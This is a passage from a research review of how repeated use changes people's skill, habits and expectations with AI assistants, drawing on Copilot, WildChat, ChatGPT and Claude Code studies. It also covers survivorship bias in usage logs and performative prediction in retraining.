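Hicke and Tomlinson avoided most of these problems by comparing each person with their own earlier behaviour. Microsoft's records did not mark anyone's first conversation, so they excluded everyone who had used Copilot between January and March 2024 and treated people who first appeared between April and September as new. They sampled about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and a similar number with 50 or more. The sample contained 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations.

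They then divided each user's active days into four equal parts and compared the first part with the last. Message complexity, measured by sentence length, rose by 6–10%, and task completion rose by 0–2%. The corresponding changes across all Copilot users were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

New users explain most of the change in the overall averages. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days of the study to 49.2% in the last ten, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson looked at people who had used Copilot on only one to four days and grouped them by when they started. The later groups differed from the earlier ones in much the same way as the overall averages had changed. These people had almost no time to learn, so practice cannot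 explain the differences.

Heavy users completed a larger share of their tasks in nearly every category. Compared with people active on ten days or fewer, people active on at least 26 days had a completion rate 19.3 percentage points higher for summarising and 3.6 points higher for factual lookups. The exception was finding a website, where heavy users' rate was 4.8 points lower. These differences don't show that practice helped, because people who became heavy users already used Copilot differently in their earliest conversations.

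When a study follows the same users over months, someone may do better in September because the company released a better model in July, rather than because they gained experience. Anthropic's comparison avoids this problem because all of its conversations took place in the same week. Hicke and Tomlinson point out that averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. If half of the users improved and half got worse by the same amount, the average would stay the same.

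### What the completion labels measured

Hicke and Tomlinson had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, label each task as completed, partly completed or not completed. To test it, they labelled 300 WildChat conversations themselves without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with each other on 62% of the conversations, a kappa of only 0.25. The model agreed with one of them on 52% (a kappa of 0.29) and with the other on 39% (0.12).

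The test sample contained equal numbers of conversations with each label, although the model labels most real conversations as completed. After adjusting for this, Hicke and Tomlinson estimated that they would agree with the model on 72% and 81% of all WildChat conversations. These figures are higher, but a judge that labeled every conversation as completed could also score well if most of them were.

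Many of the disagreements were about conversations with no real task. If a user types only "Hi" and the chatbot asks how it can help, it is unclear whether anything has been completed. In 51 of the conversations, one researcher chose "not completed" and the other chose "completed". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat the labels as a rough measure of how concrete the user's task was.

This makes the 0–2% rise hard to interpret. Users may have become slightly more successful, or they may have typed "Hi" less often. Labels this noisy could also hide a real improvement of a few points. Sentence length is a more reliable measurement, but longer sentences do not necessarily get better answers.

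### Settling on fewer uses

Copilot users also brought it 10–30% fewer kinds of task and topic in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. Hicke and Tomlinson describe this as a move from exploration to exploitation, meaning people first try many uses and then keep to a few. Marta did the same when she decided the library's assistant was good for opening hours and renewals.

Keeping to the same uses may be sensible if people have found out what the system does well, but less so if they give up on a use after one bad answer and never learn that a later version can handle it. Hicke and Tomlinson think developers may need to prompt people to try new uses, because few seem to discover them on their own.

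Experience does not seem to lead most people to write elaborate prompts either. Jin, Meng and Wang observed experienced ChatGPT users over time and divided their prompts into four components: an instruction, material to work on, a description of the desired output, and background. Of the prompts, 43.8% had one component and 18.0% had more than two. The simpler prompts may still have been adequate.

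### How typical WildChat users are

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat and found that its users were unusual. Light users are those active on ten days or fewer, and heavy users are those active on 26 or more.

| Topic | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
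| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even light users of WildChat asked for more programming and creative writing than heavy users of Copilot did. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the mix of topics on the two services using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two mixes are identical. WildChat's mix had a divergence of 0.28 from that of light Copilot users and 0.19 from that of heavy ones. They conclude that WildChat over-represents "power" users, probably because people reached it through Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

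These people ask for similar things to heavy users but return less often. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, found that nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one recorded conversation. WildChat identifies users only by a hashed IP address, so it may count some people more than once if their address changes.

Some of the conversations came from software rather than people. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of the dataset consisted of messages whose first 500 characters appeared in at least 100 conversations. One such opening, an instruction to play a character in a game's chat group, appeared more than 200,000 times. Most of the common openings arrived in bursts after August 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson left that period out of their main analysis.

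In its pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic described WildChat as skewed towards casual and creative use. This is compatible with the finding about power users, which compares WildChat with Copilot rather than Claude. Computing and mathematical tasks make up 35% of conversations on Claude's website, so WildChat can look casual by comparison even if it looks more technical than Copilot.

### Habits of wording

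Two studies of WildChat examined how individual users' wording changes over time. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) separated what people ask for from how they ask. In "Please write a Python program", for example, the program is the request and "please" is part of the phrasing. The method also separates background material and any role the user gives the chatbot, such as "write as a college student".

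Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, then followed the first messages of 139,535 conversations by 7,955 users. They turned each phrasing into a vector and counted it as a new type if it was far enough from all the user's earlier types. They did the same for the requests. For 2,032 longer-term users, the average number of types after $i$ conversations closely fitted these formulas:

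$$N_{\text{requests}} \approx 0.645\,i + 0.898, \qquad N_{\text{phrasings}} \approx 1.004\,\ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450$$

| Conversations so far | Types of request | Types of phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

People kept making new requests but phrased them in the same few ways. One user began with "Please" and "I need", dropped both within a few conversations, and ended up writing bare instructions such as "simple words only".

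Zhu and colleagues also checked that this was a change over time. A user's consecutive phrasings became more alike as the conversations went on, but this trend almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each user's conversations. The original and shuffled data included the same people, so the departure of less consistent users cannot explain the result.

Users' phrasings did not become more alike. The average distance between two users' phrasings stayed at about 0.156, while the distance between one user's successive phrasings was between 0.08 and 0.11. If practice taught everyone the same best way to ask, the distance between users should have shrunk. Users may have found different wordings that work equally well, or each may have stopped at the first one that was good enough, because a chatbot that gives a passable answer to almost anything gives users little reason to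 keep experimenting.

Users who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of their later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each user a separate baseline, and they attribute much of this difference to the early conversations. But whether a user said "please" early on is fixed for that user, so the model cannot fully separate a new habit from politeness the user already had. The researchers accept that logs like these cannot establish causes.

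None of this rules out improvement. The analysis of phrasing leaves out the background material people supply, which may matter more than the wording of their requests. Someone who always types "summarise this" could still learn to choose better documents to paste in.

### Who stays, and what unsettles a habit

Zhu and colleagues also found that people who varied their phrasing more at the start used the chatbot for longer. They measured this variation as the average distance between the phrasings in a user's first four conversations. Each increase of 0.01 was associated with about 5.6% more days of use. Experimenting may have helped these people find uses worth returning for, or more interested people may both experiment more and stay longer.

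Either explanation is a problem for comparisons by tenure. The people who remain after six months already differed in their first few conversations from those who left. If Claude's users follow the same pattern, Anthropic's high-tenure group would have survivorship bias.

Users' phrasing habits could also change when they tried a new model. WildChat offered GPT-3.5 from the start and added GPT-4 about six months later. Zhu and colleagues studied 246 users who had more than three conversations with each model. By their last few conversations with GPT-3.5, most of these users were phrasing their prompts in nearly the same way each time. The distance between those phrasings and their first few with GPT-4 was typically between 0.1 and 0.2, about as large as the differences among a new user's first conversations.

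The researchers interpret this as a return to exploration. But the measure compares people's old phrasings with their new ones, so it could also reflect a single switch from one settled phrasing to another. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how much the new phrasings differed from each other. Users also chose when to try GPT-4, and some may have done so because they had a new kind of task. The results still fit the experiments with image generators, where the model people used changed the prompts they wrote.

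### Donated ChatGPT histories

Karnam and colleagues obtained much longer histories. Under European data protection law, people can request a copy of the data a company holds about them. The researchers paid 300 ChatGPT users to request and donate their conversations. The collection, called InVivoGPT, contains about 138,000 conversations, and the average participant's history spans 714 days.

GPT-4o labelled the topic of each conversation. The researchers then measured the variety of each participant's topics with the Shannon index:

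$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the participant's conversations about topic $i$. The average rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. Those scores correspond to dividing one's conversations equally among 2.7 topics and 5.5 topics.

Copilot users narrowed their range of topics, whereas these ChatGPT users broadened theirs. The difference may be partly due to how the researchers arranged the data. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the start and end of each person's history, while Karnam and colleagues plotted averages by calendar month. The set of active users changes from month to month, so newcomers could affect the trend in those averages.

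The product also changed, and the rise became steeper after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which also brought better voice features. People may also have started using ChatGPT more often, which can raise the index by itself, because someone with two conversations in a month cannot score above 0.69 even if the topics are completely different.

Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes anyone who tried ChatGPT a few times and lost interest. This selection also matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Copilot's heavy users narrowed their range too.

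The donated histories also include no measure of success, so a wider range of topics may mean that people have become better at using ChatGPT, that the model can do more, or that people trust it with more of their lives.

### Knowing the subject

Experienced Claude users may also succeed more because they know more about their subjects. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, regardless of how long they had used AI. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a Python program must enforce and spotting a case the program mishandled.

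This study measured success more strictly, counting a session as a "verified success" only if Claude judged it successful and the record contained firm evidence, such as passing software tests or a clear confirmation from the user. The researchers compared sessions involving similar work of similar value, in the same month and on the same subject, by people in the same broad group of occupations. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and people with intermediate or higher expertise in 28–33%.

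The March report's controls could miss differences in users' expertise. Two people may both ask Claude to value a company, but one may have been valuing companies for ten years while the other is trying it for the first time. If professionals signed up earlier, the effect of their knowledge would look like an effect of using Claude for longer.

These figures may overstate the effect of expertise, because Claude rated expertise from the same record it used to judge success. It based the rating partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that goes badly could make a user look less expert. Passing tests are better evidence of success than Claude's opinion, but they do not solve this problem.

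Verified success also became more common over the study's seven months, both for people in software jobs and for everyone else, and the gap between the two groups stayed the same. Better models could produce that pattern without any change in users' skill.

### How far the results can be reconciled

The studies of Claude and Copilot differ in several ways that could affect their results.

| | Claude | Copilot |
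|---|---|---|
| Year of the data | 2026 | 2024 |
| People compared | Newer users with older ones | Each user with their earlier self |
| Time since starting | Under six months against six months or more | Six months at most |
| Common use | Computing and mathematical tasks, 35% | Simple factual lookups, 49–62% |
| Judge of success | Claude | GPT-4o-mini |

Every new Copilot user in the study would have counted as low-tenure at Anthropic, so the Copilot results cannot rule out improvement after the first six months. But it would be surprising if people barely improved for half a year and then improved noticeably, especially since their wording seems to settle within a few conversations. A major change of model could be an exception.

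The kind of use may matter more. Someone who builds software with Claude can learn to break up a job, supply the right files and check each result, while someone who asks for the height of a mountain has little to learn about how to ask. Users in 2026 also had more capable models, which may have given them more to learn.

The effects are closer in size than the studies' conclusions suggest. If completion starts at about two-thirds and rises by 2% of that, the gain is 1.3 percentage points, compared with Anthropic's 3 or 4. Learning on that scale would explain between a third and slightly under half of Anthropic's gap. Early adopters' expertise and the departure of less successful users could plausibly explain the rest. This is only a rough calculation, because the two studies measure success differently and both measures are weak. But it seems more likely that people improve a little and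 that comparing users by tenure exaggerates the improvement than that one of the studies is wrong.

The gap persists when Anthropic compares people doing the same narrow task, and it is unclear why. The published controls do not include how often people use Claude, although frequency of use made a large difference at Copilot. People who have stayed for six months may use Claude more often.

Anthropic could test this by comparing the first-week success of its long-standing users with that of people who joined in the same week and later left. If those who stayed were already more successful, practice could not explain that part of the gap. To measure learning, Anthropic could run the same users' first and latest requests for similar tasks on one unchanged model, as the researchers did with image prompts. Any improvement in the results would then come from the requests and not from a better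 Claude.

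## How repeated use changes what people expect

Using a system for a long time can change what people expect from it, even if they don't get much better at using it. Researchers can study these expectations by asking people about them, looking at which tasks people attempt, or observing how closely they check the results.

A user's opinion of an assistant and their habit of checking its answers can change separately. Marta thinks the library's assistant is poor, so she asks it only about opening hours and renewals. It has always been right about opening hours, so she no longer confirms them on the library's website. Someone who saw only that she doesn't check its answers might conclude that she thinks highly of it.

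### Voice assistants

Early evidence of lowered expectations came from the voice assistants of the 2010s, which could handle only a limited range of requests and often misheard them. For *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users between November 2014 and February 2015. Ten used Apple's Siri, and the others used Google Now or Microsoft's Cortana.

Most interviewees made up their minds about the assistant after it had failed at an important task between two and six times. One gave Siri the benefit of the doubt before deciding "you're always going to be rubbish". People then tended to use the assistant only for basic jobs such as reminders. One man stopped asking Siri to book cinema tickets after several failed attempts, and others would not let it make a phone call in case it rang the wrong person.

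People attempted less with the assistants, though they didn't necessarily expect less of them. Interviewees with little technical knowledge started with high expectations and described little change in them, but they became frustrated and experimented less. All but one of the interviewees had started by playing with their assistant, and Luger and Sellen partly blame the scripted jokes, which made the assistants seem more intelligent than they were. People who knew more about the technology expected less from the start and were more forgiving when it failed.

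How closely people checked depended on the task. Everyone wanted to see the results of complex tasks on the screen. For simple tasks, such as setting an alarm, people trusted a spoken confirmation after repeated success, unless the alarm was important.

Two especially committed users tried more as they learned more. One told Siri who his parents were so that it could remind him to call his mother when he reached his father's house. The study is based on single interviews with 14 people, so it can show that these patterns occur but not how common they are. It also relied on interviewees' memories of how their views had changed, and it excluded people who had given up on voice assistants altogether.

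### What happened to smart speakers at home

Logs record what people attempted better. Garg and Sengupta (2020), in *He Is Just Like Me*, collected 38,465 Google Home commands from 18 families, covering an average of 58 weeks. The logs showed which family member gave each command, so the researchers could follow 34 adults and 25 children separately.

Use settled into a routine early and changed fairly little after that, rather than steadily shrinking. The researchers sorted the commands into 29 categories, and 13 accounted for 80% of the adults' use. Adults kept trying new kinds of command but seldom adopted them, though children did so more often. One boy mainly played games with the speaker for the first year, then began using it for alarms, weather, music and controlling other devices.

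People who used a smart speaker for a narrow routine did not always expect little from it. One father bought a Google Home to play music and later connected his lights, fan and security system to it. He told the researchers that he could not imagine managing all these devices without voice commands. Most of his requests may have been routine, but he relied on the speaker more than he did when he bought it.

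Families also stopped using the speaker and started again. The average household had 15 weeks in which nobody used it. One family stopped in week 5, partly because they doubted it was useful and worried that it was always listening. They started again after week 30, and the mother later described them as "hooked". In a three-month study, they would have appeared to have abandoned it.

These families may have been unusually satisfied, because the researchers recruited only households where a child actively used the speaker. Long and Chilton (2023) asked why people did not use their speakers and identified four main reasons: speaking and listening were inefficient, the speakers could not handle complex tasks, people found it hard to discover what the speakers could do, and people misunderstood how they worked.

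Larger collections of logs also show people using smart speakers mainly for a few purposes. *Music, Search, and IoT* examined 193,665 commands to 82 Amazon Alexa devices and 65,499 to 88 Google Homes. The most common commands were for music, searches and controlling household devices. Many people probably bought a speaker for these purposes, so the logs do not show that disappointment had narrowed their use.

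The results may not apply to chatbots based on language models. Siri often made its failures obvious by offering a web search instead of an answer, while a chatbot can give a fluent wrong answer that the user believes. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users also narrowed their range of uses, but logs alone are not enough to tell whether those users had come to expect less.

### Five days of asking a chatbot for advice

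People's opinion of a chatbot can rise quickly. In a study by Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- The control group's chatbot knew nothing about the participant and remembered nothing from earlier days.
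- The memory group's chatbot received a summary of the previous days' conversations.
- The survey group's chatbot received a profile based on a questionnaire that the participant had filled in beforehand.

Participants rated the chatbot after every session. The table gives the average change per session in the control group. The changes in the other two groups were similar on most measures.

| Measure | Change per session |
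|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 points |
| The chatbot's competence | +0.14 points |
| The chatbot's usefulness | +0.14 points |
| Depth and intimacy of the conversation | +0.11 points |
| Willingness to take the chatbot's advice | +0.08 points |
| Pieces of personal information shared | +0.16 |
| Appropriateness of the chatbot's replies | No change |

Most of these changes are small. Closeness rose by about 0.6 points between the first session and the fifth, and averaged about 4.2 across the study. Participants rated every measure themselves except the amount of personal information, which the researchers counted in the conversations.

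Personalisation made some difference. The memory group's sharing of personal information increased faster, by about 0.25 pieces per session. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to take advice. The memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on in that session, so remembering too much cannot be the reason. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalise may have changed its replies.

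The survey group started 0.39 points below the control group on willingness to take advice, and its score rose 0.05 points per session faster. At that rate, it would have closed about half of the gap by the fifth session, although the paper describes the group as catching up.

Before and after the study, participants also rated how comfortable they were asking other people for advice. Those in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts, while the survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The researchers speculate that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire seems more obviously a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person.

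Akbulut and colleagues attribute many of the changes to repeated exposure, because they occurred in all three groups. Comparing the groups tests personalisation well but is a weaker test of exposure, because everyone talked to a chatbot and answered the same daily questions. The topics also varied, and included imagining an ideal relationship and boundaries with someone the participant knew. If later topics were more personal, people might have shared more even with a chatbot they had never used before. A fourth group that wrote about the same topics without a chatbot would have helped separate these explanations.

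Higher ratings do not show that people checked less. The closest measure of checking came from a task after the final session, in which the chatbot suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. The three groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones than the control group, which is not necessarily a mistake. Participants did the task only once, so the results cannot show whether their judgment became less careful over the five days.

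Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants were less likely to adopt an AI system's moral advice when the system gave poor reasons for it. Mistakes are harder to notice when they are well argued, and people might become less likely to look for them as they grow more confident in the chatbot.

### Students who kept going after errors

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at one American university for *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*. The histories contained 1,631 conversations from December 2022 to January 2024.

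The students often responded to a bad reply by rewording the request, asking for clarification or telling ChatGPT what was wrong. One wrote, "You're wrong, fix it immediately". Another kept going through 141 turns of errors, trying different ways to write a command in R, a programming language for statistics.

The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the messages into 41 categories, then used two statistical models to look for patterns that predicted continued use. One predicted how much a student would use ChatGPT the following week. The other, a survival model, estimated the risk that a student would stop using it. A risk ratio of 0.5 would mean that students with more of a given kind of message had half the risk of stopping in any given week.

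| What happened in the conversation | Predicted change in use the following week | Risk ratio for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT apologised | +30.8 interactions | Not reported |
| The student asked for help applying a theory | +17.5 | 0.02 |
| ChatGPT gave an unintended or inconsistent answer | −9.4 | 0.01 |
| The student expressed frustration | −11.9 | Not reported |
| ChatGPT stated a limitation | −12.0 | 0.03 |
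| The student repaired or revised a prompt | −12.6 | Not reported |

Students who used ChatGPT for code, job applications and multiple-choice questions also had a much lower estimated risk of stopping. Students need to do these tasks repeatedly, and they can often check the results by running the code or comparing an answer with their notes.

Inconsistent answers predicted less use the following week in one model but a lower risk of stopping altogether in the other. To explain both results, Ammari and colleagues suggest that repeatedly having to repair errors wears students down, while those who manage to work through an error become more committed.

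The survival model is too unreliable to support that explanation. It estimated the effects of 23 variables from only 34 students, and risk ratios as extreme as 0.01 suggest that it fitted the quirks of this small group. It also treated all 34 as having stopped, though some may simply have reached the day they exported their histories. If the variables counted messages over a student's whole history, students who stayed longer would have encountered more errors just by using ChatGPT more.

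The finding about apologies has a simpler explanation than the researchers' suggestion that apologies help to restore trust. Apologies and complaints tend to appear together because ChatGPT often apologises when a student has complained. This makes their effects hard to separate in a regression, which can assign a large positive effect to one and a large negative effect to the other. The data cannot show that adding apologies would keep students using the chatbot.

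Continued use doesn't measure trust either. A student with a deadline may return to a chatbot they distrust and check every line, and a student who trusts it may not use it in a week without assignments. To measure how a visible error affects trust, researchers could randomly choose some users to see an obvious mistake early on. In later sessions, they could compare these users with the rest on how much they trusted the chatbot, what they asked it to do and how many subtler mistakes they caught.

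### Experienced users of coding agents

Coding agents provide more direct evidence about checking. An agent can write code, run commands and change files, and it may ask the user's permission before each action. Users can turn on automatic approval, which lets the agent proceed without asking.

Experienced users of Anthropic's Claude Code use full automatic approval more often than new users, but they also interrupt more. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by around 750 sessions. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's report, says that people with around 10 sessions interrupt in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupt in around 9%.

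Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something seems wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes from these figures that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing.

That is plausible, but the figures do not show that experienced users check as much as before. A turn is everything the agent does in response to one message, and it may contain more actions when the agent does not stop for approval. Suppose a new user's turns average 10 actions and an experienced user's average 30. In 100 turns, the new user interrupts five times in 1,000 actions, and the experienced user nine times in 3,000. The experienced user interrupts more often per turn but 40% less often per action. New users also have less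 need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action when the agent asks for approval.

Some of the rise in automatic approval may also have little to do with trust. Claude Code asks for permission by default, so users may need time to find the setting and adjust it. Survivorship bias may contribute too, because people who reach 750 sessions are probably unusually keen. The interruption figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. If the approval figures do too, anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

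People who do look at permission requests can become less attentive. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. Some gave up reviewing what an agent had done because they were tired, short of time or overwhelmed by the amount of information. These self-reports help explain why checking might decline, but they do not measure the decline.

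People who carefully review a coding agent's code may still approve its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, who had used them for a median of 12 months, in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other respondents. That difference could easily be due to chance.

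An agent's action can do damage that never appears in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password. In the survey, people who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show whether freedom led to carelessness or whether either grew with experience.

Among people who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve more without looking may run into more problems, and those who have had a problem may still be more careful than they used to be, so we can't conclude from the gap that learning about incidents makes people careless.

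People who inspected diffs, which list the exact changes to each file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. They may just be more careful, but a diff also gives them something specific to check.

Researchers cannot tell from a record of approvals how carefully someone checked, because the record looks the same whether the person read the command or only glanced at it. They could estimate this by occasionally including harmless but clearly wrong actions among the requests, with users' prior consent, and recording how often the same people caught them in their first week and six months later.

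## What the logs leave out

The number of logged failures can fall when users give up, even if the assistant hasn't improved. Marta stopped asking the library's assistant about e-readers after two bad replies. The log then contained no more failures from her on that subject, just as it would have if the assistant had learned the answer.

### A log that shrinks where the system is worst

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Users start by sending an assistant 100 requests a week about topic A, of which 80% fail, and 400 about topic B, of which 20% fail. Nobody fixes the problems, so these failure rates stay the same. But some users give up, so the number of requests falls each week by 40% for topic A and 10% for topic B, half of each topic's failure rate.

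| Week | Requests about A | Failures on A | Requests about B | Failures on B | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 400 | 80 | 32% |
| 2 | 60 | 48 | 360 | 72 | 29% |
| 3 | 36 | 29 | 324 | 65 | 26% |
| 4 | 22 | 17 | 292 | 58 | 24% |

A developer who ranks topics by their number of failures would see a tie in week one, but by week four topic B would seem more than three times as urgent. The overall failure rate has also fallen by a quarter, but only because the badly served topic makes up less of the traffic. If the developer fixed topic A completely, the log would show 17 fewer failures a week, although 80 requests a week were failing before people gave up.

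Looking at each topic's failure rate helps, because topic A's stays at 80%. But the estimate gets less precise as requests decrease. With 100 requests, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, and with 22 it is about 17.

New users don't solve the problem either. If newcomers add 10 requests a week about topic A and 40 about topic B, topic A settles at 25 requests and 20 failures, while topic B holds steady at 400 requests and 80 failures. The log would show four times as many failures on B for as long as newcomers kept arriving at those rates.

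The model does not account for rewording, which raises the failure count. If someone tries three wordings before giving up, the log records three failures for one need, so a topic the system answers poorly may at first look worse than it is, and later better.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied a more general version in which developers also retrain the system on whoever remains. The expected number of users in group $k$ changes from one round to the next like this:

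$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the group's error rate or other average loss, $\nu(R_k)$ is the share of its users who stay, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. The library example uses $\nu(R) = 1 - R/2$.

In one simulation, a system at first served two groups of 1,000 users equally well. By chance, one group ended up with slightly fewer examples, so the retrained system favoured the other group, and more users from the first group left. After 500 rounds, the first group had almost disappeared from the data.

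This happened because the system had to trade accuracy for one group against accuracy for the other. An assistant with a single default answer length would face the same problem if half its users wanted one line and half wanted a page. If it could tell the two groups apart, it could satisfy both. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) adds that overall accuracy can improve during such a decline, because the shrinking group counts for less in the average.

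As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues propose training for the worst plausible mix of users, which gives more weight to examples with high losses. Developers don't need to know who belongs to which group. In a test with a text autocomplete system, the method raised satisfaction in the minority group. It works best before people leave, because it cannot give extra weight to requests that nobody sends.

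### Models that change their own training data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that considers a customer risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. A deployed model can therefore change the data that developers later use to retrain it.

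Let $\theta$ stand for the model's settings, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that people produce while that model is in use. Repeated retraining follows this rule:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

Developers collect examples $Z$ while the current model $\theta_t$ is running, then choose the parameters with the lowest average loss $\ell$ on those examples. A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss when each is evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce.

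Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature $x$ is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts that the chance of heads is $\frac{1}{2} + \theta x$. The true chance is $\frac{1}{2} + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$, so it depends partly on the prediction. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, each retraining replaces $\theta$ with $0.2 + 0.25\,\theta$. Starting from 0, $\theta$ becomes 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and converges to about 0.267.

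At $\theta = 0.267$, the average squared error is 0.179. It would be 0.170 at $\theta = 0.4$, but retraining never reaches that setting. On data collected at $\theta = 0.267$, a model with $\theta = 0.4$ has an error of 0.197, so it looks worse than the model already in use.

The better score at 0.4 comes from making the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, in *Performative Prediction* (2023). "Optimal" therefore means optimal for the developer's chosen loss, which may not be what users want.

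An invented choice between two versions of the library's assistant shows how both ideas can mislead a developer:

| | Version for quick questions | Version for research questions |
|---|---|---|
| Success on quick questions | 90% | 80% |
| Success on research questions | 30% | 80% |
| Quick questions it receives each week | 95 | 95 |
| Research questions it receives each week | 5 | 95 |
| Overall success rate | 87% | 80% |
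| Successful answers each week | 87 | 152 |

If the library starts with the first version, few people ask research questions. The second version would score 80% on that log, so the library keeps the first. If it starts with the second version, the first would score only 60% on the resulting log, so the library keeps the second. Both versions are stable, and the library's choice depends on which one it started with. The first is also performatively optimal, because the loss is an average over the requests that arrive, but it gives 65 fewer successful answers a week than the second.

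Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber because the data collected there never contradict the model. To find the missing research questions, the library would have to try the other version or ask people what they need.

Retraining can have more than one stable point only if the data react strongly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point when $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If the data react too strongly, retraining may never settle, much as Alexa kept learning and dropping the same rewrite.

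Even when retraining has a single stable point, that point can be a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$. Retraining converges, as the theorem guarantees, but to the model with the highest loss on the data its own deployment produces. Language models don't meet the theorem's conditions on the loss, so these results show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

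A more optimistic result comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Suppose a site predicts how long people will watch each video, and promotes the ones with high predictions. The average watch time is $a f^* + b f_t$, where $f^*$ is the video's quality, $f_t$ is the current prediction, and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. Hardt adds a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions, and each retraining then gives

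$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a f^* + b f_t}{1+\delta}$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and no penalty, predictions that start at zero grow to 1, 3, 7 and 15 times the true quality. With a penalty of $\delta = 2$, they converge to the true quality. So retraining can recover a signal that does not depend on the model, even when the model's influence is stronger. But if promotion affects some videos more than others, the final predictions may rank them wrongly.

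Hardt also shows that the best prediction for each kind of input stays the same when that kind becomes more or less common, as long as no kind disappears. By that reasoning, the fall in requests about topic A from 100 to 22 would not in itself teach a model worse answers. But the proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit each kind of input separately, and Hashimoto's simulated system could not fit them separately. A shrinking log is probably a smaller problem for a large model trained on millions of chats than for a developer who works through a list of the most common failures.

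### People who leave, never start or opt out

Some people are missing from the logs for reasons unrelated to any one topic. People who stopped using a service do not appear in its recent logs, and people who never tried it do not appear in any.

A similar gap affects recommendation systems. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) gives the example of a music service that offers a jazz lover only pop, so its log contains no sign of an interest in jazz. Chatbot users can type anything, so they can reveal interests the developer never thought of, but only if they think asking is worthwhile.

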